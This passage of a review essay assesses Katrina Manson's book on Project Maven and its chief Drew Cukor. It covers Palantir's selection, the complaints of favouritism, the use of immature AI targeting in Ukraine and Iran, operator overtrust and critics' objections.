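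In 2018 Google's employees discovered the contract and protested against taking part in "the business of war". Management decided not to renew it and published AI principles that included a promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance. Google dropped that promise less than seven years later. CSIS writes that Google withdrew in 2018, but according to Kraus its algorithms kept supporting Maven in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019. Manson thinks the protesters' fears were well founded, since the Maven team was already trying to put AI on drones.

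One Maven team member took a harsher view of the protesters. After an American drone strike killed ten civilians during the withdrawal from Kabul, he wrote on LinkedIn that they would have been alive if Google's resistance had not delayed the project. This is very hard to believe as stated, because Maven had no part in the strike and its algorithms were wrong more often than right in their early years. Nobody can say that they would have identified the victims as civilians and led the crew to hold fire.

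Amazon and Microsoft took on the algorithm work, but Cukor still had no map. He called Aki Jain, an early Palantir engineer he knew, and said, "It's been a minute, can I come see you?" He flew out and described more or less what became the Maven Smart System, a map on which an operator could pair a target with a weapon.

Palantir did not much want the job. Its strength was combining and analysing data, and it did not see itself as a designer of attractive screens. It was also doubtful about AI. Jain told Manson that he and everyone else at Palantir had been biased against it, and that Cukor made him "revisit his priors".

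The company then spent six months developing a pilot in competition with others. Kraus names the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory among the organisations that worked on a platform for Maven from 2018. Some competitors dropped out, and Palantir largely won.

Palantir earned little from Maven at first, but it badly needed the work. By Manson's account, its business at the Pentagon seemed likely to end soon until Maven hired it, though she told The Wire China that this is contested. By May 2025 the ceiling on its Maven contract had passed $1 billion. Users had reservations about the product, and as late as 2023 a senior commander gave the Maven Smart System a C-plus. Several members of the military told Manson that they would switch if something better came along, though switching gets harder as more of their work depends on one company.

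### Did he favour Palantir?

Palantir had made enemies in the Pentagon before Maven existed. It sued the Army in 2016 to get access to a contract, and many officials thought it arrogant. While it was building the Maven platform, its branding sometimes appeared on project documents, and even its supporters asked it to remember that this was a Pentagon project. So when the company won, some people said Cukor had given it special treatment, which he strongly denies.

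There is evidence that Cukor was close to Palantir. He had championed its software in Afghanistan, and Manson thinks it fair to say that he always expected it to win the pilot. She established that he spent hours at Palantir on Friday nights. He also coached the company on its reputation, telling it, in effect, "We think you're great," but "you need to tone it down". Jain went round the Pentagon on what he called a listening tour and others called an apology tour. An official running a competition should not normally help one entrant become more popular with his colleagues.

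But Palantir was not his first choice for the map. He approached it only after Google had left, and then had to persuade it to take part, which would be odd if he had been rigging the deal in its favor. The Friday nights fit his reputation as a relentless customer, and colleagues who were there with him kept missing their trains home. He never went on to work for Palantir and joined a bank instead.

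To judge whether the pilot was fair, one would still need to know how the team scored the entries and whether the other companies got as much of Cukor's time and advice. Manson told Hendrix that the question is hard to analyse after the fact. Cukor probably honestly believed Palantir was the best and thought he knew the result when he ran the contest. That is not corruption, but a losing company would have had reason to complain.

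### The complaints and the inspector general

People complained about Cukor, usually anonymously. According to Sankar and Hart, the complaints continued for almost his entire time at Maven. In an excerpt that Fox News published on 21 March 2026, they describe a five-page anonymous letter to his boss, the under secretary. It alleged that he kept bags of government money at home, bought expensive cars, used broad agency announcements illegally, was lining up a comfortable job for himself and was hiding a family of foreigners in his basement. Cukor had in fact sponsored the legal immigration of some foreign mathematicians.

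An Army officer investigated the claims against Cukor and found only that he had not enforced respect for rank. Cukor more or less admits this, and says he had captains who would happily tell a general he was wrong. The officer passed the more serious claims to the Naval Criminal Investigative Service, whose investigator visited the 1,400-square-foot house where Cukor lived with his wife and four children and found no cash or expensive cars. When Cukor announced his retirement, his critics tried to have him demoted to lieutenant colonel, but eventually gave up. As he was leaving, the inspector general's office told him that the investigations would stay open for years.

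Sankar and Hart call the allegations against Cukor baseless, and the wilder ones surely were. But they tell his side, largely in his words, and they work for Palantir, the company that gained most from his decisions. The excerpt never mentions the accusation that he favoured Palantir.

The DoD OIG report of January 2022, which they also rely on heavily, could not have cleared Cukor's name as they suggest, because it examined whether officials had properly monitored five Maven awards made between September 2018 and February 2020: three contracts with ECS Federal, one contract with MORSE Corporation, and a research agreement with Carnegie Mellon University. The evaluators interviewed officials remotely and compared contract documents with the rules. The evaluators did not examine how the team had chosen its suppliers, and the unredacted text does not mention Palantir or any complaint about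 Cukor. DoD OIG's *Evaluation of the Contract Administration and Oversight for Project Maven* (2020) announced a plan with a slightly different list of agencies, but that plan also covered only the running of contracts.

On that narrower subject, the report is very favorable to Cukor. As chief of Maven, he was the technical monitor for all five awards, responsible for checking that the contractors delivered what they had promised. The evaluators found that he had done this successfully and within the rules, with weekly meetings and a detailed weekly review of the contractors' finances. Their one criticism was that the team had not documented its methods, so its successors might not be able to repeat them. Sankar and Hart say that Cukor disputes even this, but according to the report, members of his team agreed with the criticism and had begun drafting the missing documents.

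The better evidence on the favouritism charge comes from Manson, who told Hendrix that, as she understands it, no complaint against Cukor was ever upheld. She has no stake in Palantir and questioned Cukor on Fridays for a year. But the investigation files are not public, and a complaint that was not upheld may still have been true.

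## How does Manson judge Cukor, and how far can her portrait be trusted?

Manson spent almost a year trying to persuade Cukor to talk to her. She had begun writing about Maven around 2023, when the Army's 18th Airborne Corps gave her an unclassified demonstration of the Maven Smart System. She told The Wire China that people kept saying she had to speak to Cukor and that he would never speak to her. They met in mid-2024, in an empty office café at J.P. Morgan in New York. He barely let her take notes, and Manson writes that he seemed to be the one conducting the interview.

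After that, Manson and Cukor talked every Friday for a year. She told Hendrix that Cukor approached hard questions rather like a drone, circling them with context before he got to the detail, but that he never dodged them. He gave her no operational details, so she relied on her other interviews and on internal documents for those.

Cukor is therefore the main source on his own motives, and he may be the only source for a few scenes, such as DeepMind ignoring his approach. Manson's account of how the software performed depends less on his word.

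Outsiders can check very little of either. Maven's secrecy prevents them from requesting emails and test reports, or looking up the department's yearly purchases in the published budget, as they normally would. According to Kraus, Maven became exempt from records requests soon after the Google protests of 2018. The public documents, mainly Work's memo and the inspector general's report, confirm who held which job and how the team ran some of its contracts. They don't show how often an algorithm was right or what happened after an operator trusted it.

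Two hundred interviews can make up for some of this, but less than one might expect, because many of the people interviewed worked together and have had years to settle on a common version of events. Some also want the credit. "Everyone wants to be known as the new Robert Oppenheimer," one former member of the Maven team told Manson.

### "A psychopath ... in the best way"

Manson judges Cukor to be "a leading historical figure in a war that hasn't happened yet". She adds that almost everyone connected with Maven seemed to think so, whether they celebrated or hated him. She meant a war between the United States and China. When Hendrix asked her in April 2026 whether that war was now happening in Iran, she said she didn't know. The United States was using Maven on an unprecedented scale, but in the war she had imagined, both sides would use AI faster than people can think.

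Nobody can test Manson's claim about a war that may never come. Her more modest claim, that whatever form American AI warfare takes will owe something to Cukor, is much easier to accept. Ethics Unwrapped goes further, crediting him with pushing the military towards AI tools "more than anyone else", especially between 2017 and 2021. That is probably right about the day-to-day effort inside the Pentagon, although he relied on Work's authority and Shanahan's rank.

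Manson writes that Cukor "bulldozed a path to his dream at personal and professional cost", and that his three decades in the military damaged his health. He infuriated people, often members of his own team. His name became a verb. "To Cukor" meant to work very long hours with great intensity, and anyone who got "Cukor-ed" had to do the same on his orders. One colleague called him "like a mastermind". Kraus quotes another who found him "Elon Musk-esque" and said that even people who hated him could see his brilliance. An early Mavenite called him "a psychopath ... in the best way".

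Even the hostile remarks contain some admiration, perhaps because Maven succeeded. Manson told Hendrix that some people who hated Cukor at the time now look back on those years as among the best of their lives. If the project had failed, they might well remember the missed trains and late nights as bad management.

Some of what Manson found about the team is harder to forgive. One job applicant, when asked why he or she wanted to work there, answered, "I want to reduce the non-American population." The team reportedly celebrated the answer and offered the applicant the job. Kraus does not say whether Cukor was involved in this, but Cukor was the team's chief. But Manson also reports that Cukor used to give the companies that supplied his algorithms a book about civilians who rescued Yazidi women abducted by ISIS, because he believed that better intelligence could have made an American rescue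 possible.

### Sending unready AI to war

Cukor wanted to use barely tested AI in live wars partly to improve the software and win the troops' trust. According to Texas Public Radio's interview with Manson, he also wanted to build the surrounding systems and the operators' habits while the algorithms were still poor, so that the military would be ready to use better ones when they arrived.

Later events support this last point. The Maven Smart System now contains large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, which barely existed when Cukor began. Experience in Ukraine also supports him, because it revealed a problem that scoring an algorithm on test images would not have found. Manson told Mosley that in 2022 the platform often took eight seconds to load, and that after a lot of investigation the team discovered that data was crossing the Atlantic as many as four times on its way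 to the user.

The early trials were also less reckless than they sound. The team ran its first algorithms alongside operations, at bases near the fighting, without making them part of those operations. The software processed the same video that the analysts watched, and no strike had to depend on it. When asked about the consequences of the early mistakes, Manson said that operators were furious and refused to use the software.

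The main objection is that troops learn about the faults in combat. Manson told Hendrix that operators need to work through the worst cases beforehand, and that "too often those worst case scenarios are learned in the field". According to Ethics Unwrapped, the targeting software in Ukraine gave positions up to 50 metres off, enough for an accurate rocket to hit the wrong building.

Operators can also trust software too much. They switch off software that is obviously bad, as they did in Somalia, which limits the harm it does. Software that is usually right is more dangerous in this respect, because people stop checking it. One officer described to Manson how he agreed with the algorithm's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." He may have looked carefully each time or stopped looking, and an observer would find it hard to tell whether he was showing the trust that Cukor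 wanted to build or the complacency that Cukor's critics fear.

Manson's evidence shows that using the software in the field helped, but it doesn't show what harm, if any, the method did. If one of the software's early detections ever helped to kill the wrong person, the evidence would be in strike records that the military does not publish.

### From Ukraine to Iran

Maven's greatest successes came after Cukor left in late 2021. By May 2022 the 18th Airborne Corps was regularly sending the Ukrainians "points of interest". The Americans chose that phrase so they would not have to say they were picking Ukraine's targets. These points often included a location, an elevation and a time. Kraus reports that the corps sent 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest. In one case the Ukrainians hit a target 18 minutes after the Americans identified it.

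Saul David admits in *Command & Deploy* that he and other analysts credited Ukraine's gains that summer to American HIMARS rocket launchers, without realising that Maven was helping to aim them. A Ukrainian officer told Manson that Maven's impact the following year "was huge". The officer's opinion deserves more weight than most because he did not help build the system and his reputation did not depend on it.

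In February 2024 US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Maven to narrow down some of the 85 targets it struck in Iraq and Syria. The number of users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September, according to a Pentagon official quoted in Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). NATO's version became fully operational in June, according to Rozouvan's *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* (2026). The Pentagon is also extending the platform to logistics, supply chains and budgets, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026).

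All this supports Manson's view that Cukor's project mattered. It is weaker evidence that Cukor himself was indispensable, because other people made the system work in Ukraine, above all General Chris Donahue, who commanded the corps and expanded its support. But Donahue had a platform to expand because Cukor had got Palantir to build one and found a unit to try it.

The most widely repeated measure of Maven's effect comes from an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. The official told Manson that the United States could once hit fewer than 100 targets a day, that computer vision raised this to 1,000, and that large language models raised it to 5,000. CSIS uses the same tenfold and fivefold increases in its explainer, but it traces the fivefold figure to an anonymous official in Manson's book, so the explainer may not independently confirm her account.

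The starting figure is also puzzling. Mosley says the 1,000 targets struck on the first day of the Iran war were nearly double the scale of the opening campaign against Iraq in 2003. If she means a single day in 2003, American forces were hitting more than 500 targets a day long before Maven existed. The official may have counted only new targets that staff could find and process within the day, not those planners had listed in advance.

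The Iran war also shows that a military may strike fewer targets than its systems make possible, since aircraft still need fuel, bombs and rested crews. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in September that Maven had helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. That averages about 342 a day, roughly a third of the 1,000 that computer vision supposedly made possible and less than a tenth of the 5,000.

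Hitting more targets doesn't make a force more accurate, and at the same error rate it leads to more mistakes. If one target in every hundred is a mistake, a force that hits 100 targets a day makes one mistake a day, and a force that hits 5,000 makes 50. On the first day of the war, an American missile struck a girls' school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 165 people, most of them schoolgirls. A preliminary military investigation found that outdated intelligence was the likely cause. By late March nobody had confirmed whether AI played any part. Manson told Mosley that if a database wrongly lists a school as a target, AI that draws on the database can't correct the error unless somebody has also set the AI to check other sources, such as an ordinary online map.

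A high number of strikes does not win a war either. In April Manson told Hendrix that the United States had not yet achieved its stated aims in Iran, despite everything it had hit. She quoted former defense secretary Jim Mattis, who had recently said that targeting is no substitute for strategy.

Maven's formal status is less settled than its popularity suggests. The computer-vision work at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency became a program of record in 2023, according to Defense Daily. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) reports that the deputy secretary's memo of March 2026 set a deadline of the end of September for the Maven Smart System to become one, with almost two dozen instructions for meeting it. In late November, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent,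 2026) mentioned that order but did not say whether the department had carried it out. Pentagon spokespeople would not tell Vincent who was running the program. The office responsible for it, renamed the Super Intelligence Office after President Trump ordered "AI" replaced with "super intelligence", had removed all but its two most senior officials from its website.

### Cukor's own doubts

Cukor himself has reservations about the technology. When Manson met him again, he said it had "dark parts" and that Americans should know its flaws as they used it. He asked her, "We have all this tech; are we the best custodians of it?" He admires Palantir's Alex Karp, but Manson says in Bateman and Manson that he finds some of Karp's public remarks about killing unfortunate.

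In March 2026, weeks after the strike on the school, Cukor gave Albergotti (2026) an interview, published as *Pentagon AI architect on the future of warfare*. He expected some kind of review and asked, "Where does the human belong in this process?"

Cukor is asking this a little late, since he designed much of the process. Manson had already found part of the answer from spending time with the people developing the Maven Smart System in 2023 and 2024. Their model of a military decision had humans acting at six points. With the platform, computers replaced them at three, and at another the human became more of a supervisor. A commander still made the final decision to strike. Cukor's doubts seem sincere, but they concern how his country will use the technology. In what he told Manson and Albergotti, he does not say that he should have built it differently or more slowly.

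Cukor's wife, Kirsten, is no fan of war, Manson told Hendrix, but has made her peace with her husband's work because she thinks that if anyone is going to wage war, it should be someone ethical. She once half-joked to him that she might end up like the widow of the Winchester rifle family, who according to legend kept rebuilding her house because she was haunted by the ghosts of people the rifles had killed. She wondered whether her own ghosts would be dead Russians.

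### What the reviewers object to

Most reviewers admired the book, and the *Financial Times* shortlisted it for its business book of the year. Their objections are more useful here.

Kraus wonders whether Manson sometimes got a curated view, since people who lead military projects generally try to control what outsiders learn. He also finds her consistently neutral and willing to set out conflicting accounts. The embarrassing details are better evidence against a curated view than her tone is, because a team managing its image would hardly have volunteered the expletives on the training images, the software that operators disconnected or the applicant who wanted fewer foreigners. But people can be frank about old failures and still keep quiet about recent ones. Her evidence is richest on the years before 2022, when Maven was small. On Iran, which matters far more, she has had to rely more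 heavily on what Central Command chooses to release.

Pollard thinks the book risks overstating how new all this is, because armies have always used technology to kill more efficiently. He partly answers his own objection by describing an effect that a better rifle doesn't have on its user. If software finds and sorts targets fast enough, he writes, the human may become "a validator of machine-assisted workflows", still formally in charge but doing little more than approving.

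He also complains that the story of visionary operators against backward officials at headquarters is sometimes too obvious. The criticism is fair, and it applies to the portrait of Cukor, who is the visionary. Because the book is built around his struggle, it is easy to see everyone who slowed him down as an obstacle, though some of the officials who resisted him had sensible reasons. Manson does record people who thought that Cukor cut corners or favoured Palantir, so a careful reader can find the other side.

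Jonathan Boff makes the broadest criticism in *Accelerating the 'kill chain'* (The Spectator, 2026). He enjoyed the book but thinks America loses wars because it tries to solve political problems by force, which Maven's faster targeting can't fix. He also doubts that AI has changed war as much as people claim. He argues that drones and AI targeting have brought stalemate in Ukraine. In Iran, after an opening burst that he thinks owed more to advance planning than to AI, the pace of strikes was roughly the same as in Iraq in 2003.

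The average of 342 targets a day fits what Boff says about pace, and Manson would probably agree with much of the rest. She has spent years thinking about Jan Bloch, a Polish banker who argued in 1899 that mass-produced rifles would bring long wars and stalemate instead of quick victories. Boff's criticism is harder on Cukor. According to Manson, Cukor wanted America to try to defeat its enemies rather than destroy them. He told her that AI should help with planning and preparation as well as targeting, but so far the Pentagon has mostly advertised his system by the number of targets it helps to hit.
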